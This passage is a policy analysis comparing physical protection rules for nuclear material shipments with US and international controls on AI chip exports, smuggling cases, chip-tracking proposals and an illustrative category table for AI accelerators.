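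Part 73 calls a Category I amount a "formula quantity", and the formula is the one from DOE's 1979 order. The research reactor fuel in the earlier example is a formula quantity.

The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* copies the convention's Annex I word for word, including its requirement for escorts, which doesn't say how many. Other sections of Part 73 specify the numbers and set a performance test. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the protection system must be able to "engage and impede" attackers until local police arrive. The NRC can require more than the listed measures, or accept different ones if the overall protection is good enough.

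### Ten days' notice

A company planning a Category I or II shipment has to notify the NRC's Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response in writing. Under the eCFR's *Requirement for advance notice of shipment of formula quantities*, the notice must arrive at least 10 days before the shipment leaves. It contains:

- the names, addresses and telephone numbers of the shipper, receiver and carriers
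- the elements, isotopes, enrichment and quantity
- the modes of transport, transfer points and routes
- the expected times of departure, entry into each country on the route, and arrival

The company then telephones the NRC's operations centre at least two days before departure, again two hours before, and once the cargo has arrived. It must also report any schedule change of more than six hours. Calls that contain classified or other protected security information go over a secure line.

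The same section covers shipments of irradiated reactor fuel. For Category III exports, NRC's *Requirement for advance notice and protection of export shipments* also requires at least 10 days' notice. The convention sets no minimum notice period for any material. The American notice goes to the NRC rather than to foreign governments, but it gives the United States the dates it needs to inform transit states under Article 4.

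The NRC must also approve the security arrangements for a Category I shipment beforehand. The rule on this still refers to a "seven-day notice", probably a leftover from an older version, but the notice is due ten days before the shipment.

### Seven armed escorts

A formula quantity travelling by road needs seven armed escorts, at least two of them in the cargo vehicle. The eCFR's *Transportation physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* lets the company use either a specially designed truck that resists break-ins and can be immobilized, with two escort vehicles, or an armoured car with three escort vehicles. The escorts may also drive, so seven people can run the whole convoy. The smallest convoy under the IAEA's suggestions has four people, who may be unarmed in some countries.

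The escort vehicles must be bullet-resistant, and the escorts' weapons must include handguns, shotguns and semiautomatic rifles. Escorts have to requalify every 12 months. Their instructions allow deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others. The convoy keeps to main highways and stops only for fuel, rest or emergencies. At each stop, seven armed people must be available and three of them must watch the cargo compartment continuously.

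The convoy calls its control centre at least every half hour, and the rule also requires a backup means of communication. If a call doesn't come, the company must immediately alert the police and the NRC. Thieves who silenced every radio just after a call could have almost 30 minutes before anyone missed the convoy, which is as long as the entire robbery took in the earlier invented example.

The numbers change with the mode of transport:

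| Mode | Armed escorts on the move | Guarding at stops | Regular contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7, with at least 2 in the cargo vehicle | 7 armed people, 3 watching the cargo | Every half hour |
| Rail | 7, with at least 3 watching the shipment car | Escorts get off to watch and check locks when practicable | Every half hour |
| Air | 2 | 7 armed people at scheduled stops, 3 watching the cargo | No interval set |
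| Sea | 2 | At least 2 armed people watching the cargo area in port | Every six hours |

Moving the cargo from one vehicle to another also requires at least seven armed people. Five protect the shipment, and the other two wait at a separate spot, such as a car with a radio, so that a single attack can't stop everyone from calling for help. The commander calls the pair every 30 minutes. Whoever holds the cargo must receive copies of the next crew's photo badges in advance, and may release the cargo only after comparing them with the badges the crew carries.

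The American rule for sea transport is less strict than the IAEA's advice in one respect. The IAEA recommends a ship that carries nothing but nuclear material, while the American rule calls for a container ship and requires only that the nuclear material have its own shipping container. The rule dates from 1979, long before Revision 5. The NRC could still demand a dedicated ship under its power to add measures.

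The rule also sets no maximum time for the police to arrive, so whether seven escorts are enough depends on how quickly police can reach a given stretch of road. The company must make arrangements with police forces along the route, and independent reviewers must audit those commitments at least every 12 months.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The main requirements did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. As of 9 July 2026, the escort section had last been amended in 2018 and the notice section in 2020.

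The NRC's current transport security rules may not last much longer. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations so that companies can deploy new nuclear technology faster. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) explains that the security proposal of June 2026 is part of that work. The NRC says it aims to replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a performance-based framework. Fixing the number of escorts and the interval between calls is prescriptive in this sense, although the proposal does not change the paragraph on Category II shipments. The NRC also plans a rule to streamline its regulations on exports of reactor equipment and materials.

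In February 2026 the NRC stopped work on three planned rules to strengthen security for spent fuel and a future underground repository. *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that one reason was the executive order's change in priorities.

### Where American protection ends

When a formula quantity leaves the country by sea or air, two armed escorts stay with it until workers unload it at a foreign terminal and the receiver's agents take over. The escorts may have to hand their weapons to the local authorities on arrival. The exporter must arrange security at the terminal in advance. After the handover, the material's protection depends on the receiving country.

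Before licensing an export of nuclear material, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to find that the receiving country will protect it adequately. This is one of the eCFR's *Export licensing criteria*. Others require IAEA safeguards, prohibit use in explosives, and require US approval before the material goes on to another country. Exports above a very small amount (3 g for plutonium) also need a formal nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the recipient. For reactor fuel made from highly enriched uranium, the NRC must also determine that the reactor can't run on a lower enrichment and that the recipient has promised to switch when it can.

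The eCFR's *Physical security standards* defines "adequate" as at least comparable to INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations. A foreign government that ignores those recommendations can therefore lose its supply of American fuel. The regulation names Revision 5, so the NRC will probably have to amend the regulation before it can hold buyers to Revision 6.

The NRC bases its finding on a written assurance from the recipient's government that its protection is at least comparable to INFCIRC/225, and on information from visits, exchanges with the country and other sources. The NRC judges the country as a whole and keeps the finding under review. It doesn't have to inspect the building where the fuel will end up, even though protection can vary between reactors in the same country.

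The written assurance usually adds little new information. NRC officials told auditors that the foreign government confirms, before each export, that the material will be subject to its cooperation agreement with the United States. This confirmation doesn't show whether the government meets the obligation it has accepted.

### What the visits found

American teams drawn from the State Department, the NRC, DOE and DOE's laboratories have visited foreign sites since 1974. They talk to the host government about its rules, look at the site's protection and compare it with the IAEA's recommendations. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined records of these visits.

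The teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met the recommendations on 27 visits, or 49 percent, and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team couldn't assess the site or the paperwork was missing. If those seven are excluded, sites met the recommendations on 56 percent of visits.

This is a poor record for places whose governments had nearly all promised adequate protection. The results don't show that half of all foreign sites were badly guarded, because the agencies gave priority to countries with large amounts of HEU or plutonium, and earlier failures could prompt a new visit. A failure could mean anything from a weak fence to a missing guard force. The results also concern buildings, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the same countries would protect a convoy.

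None of the 27 cooperation agreements in force gave the United States a right to check physical protection at foreign sites, so every visit needed the host's permission. The arrangement with India on reprocessing plants, described earlier, was a rare exception because it provided for visits. Most agreements allowed the two sides to review physical protection and consult on it, but three, negotiated before 1978, didn't require adequate protection.

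The agencies aimed to visit each country with a Category I amount of American material at least every five years. GAO estimated that they had met this goal for two countries since 1987 and missed it for 21. It identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of HEU and had never had a visit. In 13 of the 21 cases where a site failed, a team took five years or longer to return.

Visits could still improve security. At one site, a team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later saw a 12-foot fence under construction there and an armed guard outside the building that held the Category I material. At another reactor, the site supervisor rejected the team's findings, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA's text was open to interpretation.

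The United States had the most influence when a country wanted something from it. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for American HEU and a team then visited the site. The supplier has less to bargain with once the fuel has arrived, but an assurance given at export may have to hold for decades, since cooperation agreements often run for 30 years or more.

In 1993, U.S. agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg of exported HEU. Nobody can draw up a complete list of sites to visit without knowing where the material is.

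### The agencies' replies

GAO recommended that the State Department seek access rights in new and renewed agreements. DOE, the NRC and the State Department disagreed, because they considered the rights unnecessary and thought asking for them could damage sensitive relationships. DOE and the NRC added that other countries might demand the same access to American sites. The State Department said teams had been able to visit every site they asked to see. It also worried that the American nuclear industry would lose business under tougher terms.

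The point about reciprocity is serious, and GAO changed its recommendation to account for it. The State Department's point about access is weaker, because a team can be refused access only to sites it asks to see.

As another measure of success, DOE said that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when thieves took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. That record is limited evidence of good security, because such thefts are so rare that a badly guarded site could go decades without one. The facility that lost the rods was still well below the IAEA's standard in 1990. GAO also noted that a count of reported thefts is hard to rely on when the inventory is incomplete.

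The State Department never sought the access rights. It told GAO in 2015 that it didn't believe partner countries would accept them, and by September 2016 Congress had not acted either, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. DOE made progress on other points, completing a first inventory of American HEU abroad in 2013 and working with other agencies on a formal method for deciding which sites to visit first.

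### A second audit

The results looked better in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), which covered 53 assessments of 43 sites between April 2009 and March 2015. On the first visit in that period, 32 sites met the recommendations and 13 did not. These figures add up to 45, two more than the 43 sites reported, so the share that passed was between 71 and 74 percent. Six of the failures were at Category I sites.

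GAO called this an improvement, and it probably was. But the audits overlap by more than a year, and the first counted visits while the second counted sites, so a site that failed three times would count three times in the first audit and once in the second.

The larger problem was that American teams had not visited some sites in at least 20 years. GAO identified 11 of these, four in Category I and seven in Category II, which together held more than 3,500 kg of American HEU. The 32 good results are not evidence about these sites, and a government that refuses visits may have something to hide or may only object to foreign inspectors.

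DOE agreed that teams should visit such sites where feasible. It said it was already scheduling visits by priority, and that political difficulties had delayed or blocked some of them. GAO answered that DOE had not shown it had asked to visit all 11. DOE's account of political difficulties also seems inconsistent with the State Department's statement four years earlier that every request had succeeded.

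GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, citing work that DOE had finished by September 2014, a year before the audit came out. The decision therefore doesn't show that anyone has visited the 11 sites since the audit.

### Peer reviews

A government that doesn't want American inspectors can instead invite the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which sends a team of experts from several countries to compare the state's arrangements with the agency's guidance. GAO counted 49 missions to about 30 countries by the end of 2010. The total has since passed 100, and NTI treats the growth as a sign that peer review has become widely accepted.

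These reviews may be easier for a host to accept, because they don't put one country in the position of judging another. But at the recent pace of five missions a year, at most 25 countries would get one in any five-year period, which is the interval the American agencies set themselves for Category I material. A government that neglects its security can also avoid a review by never asking for one.

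## How governments control and track AI chip shipments

Governments regulate the movement of AI chips across borders mainly through export controls, which determine whether a shipment may leave and who may receive it. American law matters most, because Nvidia and its main competitor AMD are American and the United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. An AI chip going from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Malaysia can therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

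### Speed and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security classifies chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed explained earlier, and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced performance density because buyers could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by combining many small chips that were each below it.

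| Class | What puts a chip in it |
|---|---|
| Stricter | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| Less strict | TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92 |

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19, which puts it well within the stricter class. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density is about 2.9, just outside both classes. Even so, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

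The classes describe a single chip, so a shipment of ten thousand H100s is in the same class as a shipment of one. A larger load of plutonium, by contrast, can move up a category.

### Destination and end user

Whether a chip in one of these classes needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will use it. The rules are strictest for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Export law lists the embargoed countries as "Country Group D:5".

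A licence is also required if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in one of these places, even if the recipient itself is somewhere else. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo needs a licence for chips that a Japanese company can buy without one. This has been the law since November 2023, and the bureau clarified it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

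The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications to sell the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China, instead of usually denying them. The exporter must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test that they perform as specified. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the laboratory may test a sample from each batch, and that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.

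The January rule also comes closer to physical protection than the other American rules on chips. An applicant has to address the physical security of the chips at the final recipient (the "ultimate consignee") and how that recipient will keep unauthorized people from using them remotely. These conditions apply where the chips will be used, after the journey is over.

### The rule of November 2026

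The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", which means it applies at once while the public can still comment, here until 19 January 2027.

An interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The requirement does not cover chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores earlier licence requirements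 for two other groups of countries that the United States considers risky, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The exclusion assumes that an American owner is less likely to pass chips on. This seems reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation and other assets to lose, but less so for a small, newly registered American company. The value of the reports will also depend on whether anyone checks them.

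The rule's other main control covers renting out computing power. Before November, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could lawfully use ones located in another country over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that export controls didn't cover cloud computing.

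Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is a total of 12,000,000 TPP, which works out as follows for H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The control applies worldwide, even in countries where the chips themselves need no licence. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

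The table below applies these rules to a shipment of 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP.

| Recipient and use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan, for its own use | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, for its own use | Yes, because of the destination |
| American company in Malaysia, for its own use | No, if the exporter reports it |
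| American company in Malaysia, to rent all of them to a Chinese company | Yes, because the rental exceeds 12 million TPP |

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as one system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unlinked data centres might therefore stay under the threshold, much as a shipper can lower a nuclear cargo's category by dividing the cargo among trucks. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments.

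Very little of this concerns chips in transit. The rule's 30-day clause for certain shipments already on their way when it took effect determines which licence requirement applies to them, but does not address how they are guarded.

The bureau also warns that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or require new licences for chips going there. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, responded within days. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports the government's position on 18 November, a day before the rule took effect.

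### Quantity tiers that never applied

An earlier American rule did depend on the number of chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and small quantities.

The exception for small amounts let a recipient import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents. Companies from arms-embargoed countries could not use it. Above that amount, most countries had a national allowance of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and individual companies could apply for a special status that allowed them more. A government could double its country's allowance by reaching an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. This was probably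 the closest chip rules have come to the nuclear convention's assurances between governments, although it concerned how many chips a country could buy rather than how to protect them in transit.

The small-order exception counted a recipient's purchases over a whole year, whereas the nuclear table counts only the material on one conveyance. A buyer therefore could not have avoided the chip limit by splitting an order into several shipments. But a smuggler could have set up several front companies and claimed 1,700 chips a year for each, so enforcing the limit would have depended on exporters finding out who controlled their customers.

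Nobody knows how well this would have worked. Exporters were due to comply with most of the changes from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. The tiers are still a useful precedent, because officials wrote quantity limits in TPP and considered 1,700 H100s a year too few to justify requiring a licence.

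### Malaysia's notice rule

Countries that chips pass through can make their own rules. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin now required a permit. Companies and individuals must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the chips or use them for a restricted activity. The ministry based this on a clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on the country's control list.

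Malaysia's 30-day notice period for AI chip exports is three times as long as the one American regulators set for shipments of weapons-usable uranium. The American rule applies to every such uranium shipment, while the Malaysian rule depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. The Malaysian notice is meant to give officials time to stop a sale.

Smugglers are unlikely to give a month's notice, but the rule lets Malaysia punish them for failing to do so without having to prove a breach of American law. The rule may have more effect on honest freight companies, which now have a reason to ask what is in the boxes and where they are going next.

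### Trackers in the boxes

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The servers came from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. One shipment in 2024 had large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers.

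Officials used the trackers to investigate particular shipments and gather evidence against people who profit from illegal sales. Investigators may have good reason to let a shipment continue if they want to find the final buyer. A nuclear control centre, however, tracks its cargo so that it can send help while the cargo can still be saved.

Smugglers know about the trackers. According to Reuters, an affidavit in a criminal case describes one participant telling another to check a batch of servers carefully for them. Hidden trackers probably work best when smugglers can't tell which shipments have them, and a device on the outside of a box may be there to make them think they have found the only one.

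### How chips left the lawful route

The affidavit comes from an August 2025 case in which federal prosecutors charged two people who ran a company near Los Angeles with exporting Nvidia chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. According to the prosecutors, the company sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder arranges transport for other companies and often stores or repacks goods on the way, so it can receive a cargo without being the customer. The named recipients don't appear to have paid for the shipments. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

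If the allegations are true, the plan was unlawful from the start, but the chips left the lawful route at the forwarders' warehouses. Carriers may have delivered every box on time to the address on its label.

In another case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Houston-area company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them. In related charges, prosecutors alleged that other people had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before export. They also alleged that employees of a Hong Kong logistics company took part in the conspiracy.

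The largest criminal case so far began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The participants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

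| Case | Where the chips left the lawful route | How the participants hid it | Status of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Named recipients who were not the real customers | Allegations |
| Texas, 2025 | Before export from the United States | False descriptions and recipients | Guilty pleas; relabelling alleged in related charges |
| New York, 2026 | After delivery to a buyer in Southeast Asia | Unmarked boxes and dummy servers | Allegations |

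In each of these cases, the people who diverted the chips had bought them or were holding them for the buyer, so no robbery took place. Guards on the truck would not have prevented the diversion, because they would have been protecting a delivery to the smugglers.

The cases probably overrepresent smuggling among all the ways chips go missing, since prosecutors bring export-control charges for smuggling and would treat a hijacked truck as ordinary theft. They also include only schemes that investigators discovered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and the possibility that some of those chips went to China. That would be larger than any of the three cases, but the reports as Johnson describes them don't establish how many chips were diverted,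 if any, or by what route.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make it easier to find out where chips are after delivery. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version's central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".

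The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips.

A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

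maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within about 1,000 km, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km from Singapore, could pass this test, but one in Shanghai, 3,800 km away, could not. A slow response is harder to interpret, because network congestion can delay a message from a chip that is where it should be.

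The method also needs the chip to have power and a network connection. A chip in a crate has neither, so it could disappear in transit and nobody would know until it failed to report from its destination. Smugglers would have at least until the planned delivery date, and longer if the data centre was slow to install its equipment. The missing signal would then give investigators a reason to look into the shipment, which they may not have under current rules.

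Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weak evidence. However, Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, which gave it an easy opportunity to deny the account.

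Rehman objects that a company could prepare for the bill's "periodic" audits at the approved destination if it knew when inspectors were coming. The dummy servers in the New York case suggest that this is a real danger. Someone with time to fill a warehouse with fakes would probably pass an audit that only counted boxes. Inspectors would do better to arrive without warning and switch on a random selection of machines.

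The bill was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Congress had been considering it since the summer as part of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes this as the last approval the package needed. One of the other measures would stop sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not voted on the final text.

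### Protection on the road

No American export rule on AI chips appears to require guards, regular contact with a control centre or secure storage during transit. The January 2026 conditions cover security at the destination, and the November rule covers who may use the chips. Malaysia requires notice and a permit, but its announcement set no security standards for trucks or warehouses. The bureau can attach conditions to individual licences and doesn't normally publish them, so some shipments may have security terms that outsiders can't see.

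The Chip Security Act could change this if it passes. Its definition of a chip security mechanism includes "a physical security mechanism", and the Commerce Department might read that to cover a tracker or an electronic seal on a crate. But the committee's text gives audits at the destination as an example, and the debate in Congress has been about where chips end up.

General transport rules, which are the same for chips as for other goods, provide some protection. Chips usually travel by air, and aviation security rules require airlines or approved companies to screen cargo and then keep anyone from tampering with it. These rules exist to keep bombs off aircraft, but they also make it harder to steal from a pallet between the screening and the flight.

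Companies rely on commercial standards to protect chips from theft. The Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry group, publishes security requirements for trucks and warehouses that handle valuable goods, with stricter levels for greater risks. A chip company can write these requirements into its contract with a carrier, and an insurer can make them a condition of cover. A pallet of H100s may therefore travel in a tracked truck with a hardened lock and two drivers, but only because its owner wants to avoid losing several million dollars. The IAEA would call this prudent management practice, the level of protection for nuclear material below Category III.

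## A trial category table for AI accelerators

The nuclear categories are roughly based on how much plutonium or enriched uranium a weapon needs. A table for AI accelerators would need a similar quantity. The American export classes don't provide one because they grade individual chips by speed and density, but some proposals for international limits on AI do count chips. One of the most specific is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect a catastrophe if companies use present methods to build AI far more capable than humans.

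### A draft agreement with a chip limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would halt work on such systems until researchers know how to make them safe. The main control is on training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the draft divides runs into three bands:

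- Up to 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, the developer must report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training altogether.

Further training of models that already exist has a lower ceiling of 10²³.

The ban starts at a low level. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making models of a given size more capable. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

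To enforce the limits, the draft requires states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips in the same building count as a cluster even if no network connects them, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. A separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, is meant to stop people from training a large model across many small clusters. The H200 has the same speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, according to a table from Wccftech, a technology news site. Ten H200s would therefore exceed the memory limit, though their speed counts as only 10 H100-equivalents.

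Sixteen undeclared H100s could pass the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A limit below 16 would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days, but to need two years for the smallest covered clusters. They still leave open lowering the limit to eight later.

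The draft requires each state to keep a register of its covered clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. The state must also give the coalition's technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. If the chips cross a border, both states must settle the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. Newly made chips stay under monitoring from the factory until someone installs them in a declared facility.

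This is more notice than American regulators require for a shipment of plutonium. But the article on transfers does not require guards, secure vehicles or a response force. International inspectors would accompany all major transfers while states are gathering their existing chips into monitored facilities, for the stated purpose of accounting. They could report a robbery but would have no particular means of stopping one.

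### Registries and chains of custody

Other proposals focus on tracking who has each chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that comply with shared AI safeguards. The agreement would begin with a registry tracking each chip from fabrication to destruction. Reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry.

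The next step is a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each moment. Random audits would check the record, and the proposal argues that auditors needn't inspect every chip or seller because a data centre for the largest training runs needs so many chips. If a chip goes missing, the last holder in the record would be liable, which gives every freight company and warehouse a reason to look after the chips but lets each decide how well to protect them.

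*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each chip a cryptographic identifier and logging every change of owner in a central database. Customs officers would check shipments against the database and seize undeclared chips. Auditors would also review physical security at the data centres that house the chips, including access controls and tamper-proof enclosures. However, the sections on the registry and chain of custody set no standard for trucks or warehouses along the route.

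*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes slightly closer to protection in transit, since it would have firms document the storage of components as well as their transfer. Storage records could have helped investigators in the smuggling cases where chips passed through freight forwarders' warehouses, but keeping records does not ensure that a warehouse is physically secure.

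*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a chip registry "analogous to nuclear material accountancy" and considers it feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023. The analogy is good, but accountancy is part of nuclear safeguards. These proposals borrow that part of the nuclear system and mostly leave out physical protection, probably because their designers worry more about a state or company misusing its own chips than about a gang stealing a truckload.

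### From a training limit to a number of chips

The training limit in MIRI's draft can supply the missing quantity, which is the amount of hardware that could complete a prohibited training run within a set time. The definition needs a time limit because even a single H100 would eventually finish the run, reaching 10²⁴ operations after about 32 years.

The table below is only an illustration. Neither MIRI nor any government has proposed it, and it treats the ban above 10²⁴ as if it were already law. The calculation is:

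number of chips = training limit / (chip speed × utilization × time)

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of this speed that a chip reaches in practice, since it spends part of its time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 then performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (0.99 × 10¹⁵ before rounding), and the banned run takes about 1.01 billion chip-seconds. Dividing by the number of seconds available gives:

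- 90 days: 1.01 billion / 7.78 million ≈ 130 chips
- one year: 1.01 billion / 31.5 million ≈ 32 chips
- two years: 1.01 billion / 63.1 million ≈ 16 chips

These numbers become the floors of the three categories.

| Category | H100-equivalents in the load | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| I | 130 or more | About 90 days or less |
| II | At least 32, under 130 | About 90 days to a year |
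| III | At least 16, under 32 | About one to two years |
| Below III | Under 16 | More than two years |

The periods are a matter of judgment. Ninety days is also the longest the draft lets a state go between updates to its register, so thieves with a Category I load could finish a banned run by the time the next update was due. Two years gives the same threshold of 16 as MIRI's draft, except that the draft covers only clusters above 16, while Category III includes a load of exactly 16, such as two eight-chip servers. One year is a step between the two.

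The Category I threshold for chips has no safety margin, whereas the threshold for plutonium is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. With the same margin, Category I for chips would begin at about 32 H100-equivalents and include all of Category II. As the table stands, three Category II shipments of 50 H100s each would be more than enough for the 90-day run.

### Classifying a mixed cargo

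A load with several types of chip needs a common unit. Each type's total processing performance (TPP), divided by the H100's 15,824, gives its value in H100-equivalents. The shipper multiplies this by the number of chips and adds up the types:

E = n₁ × r₁ + n₂ × r₂ + …

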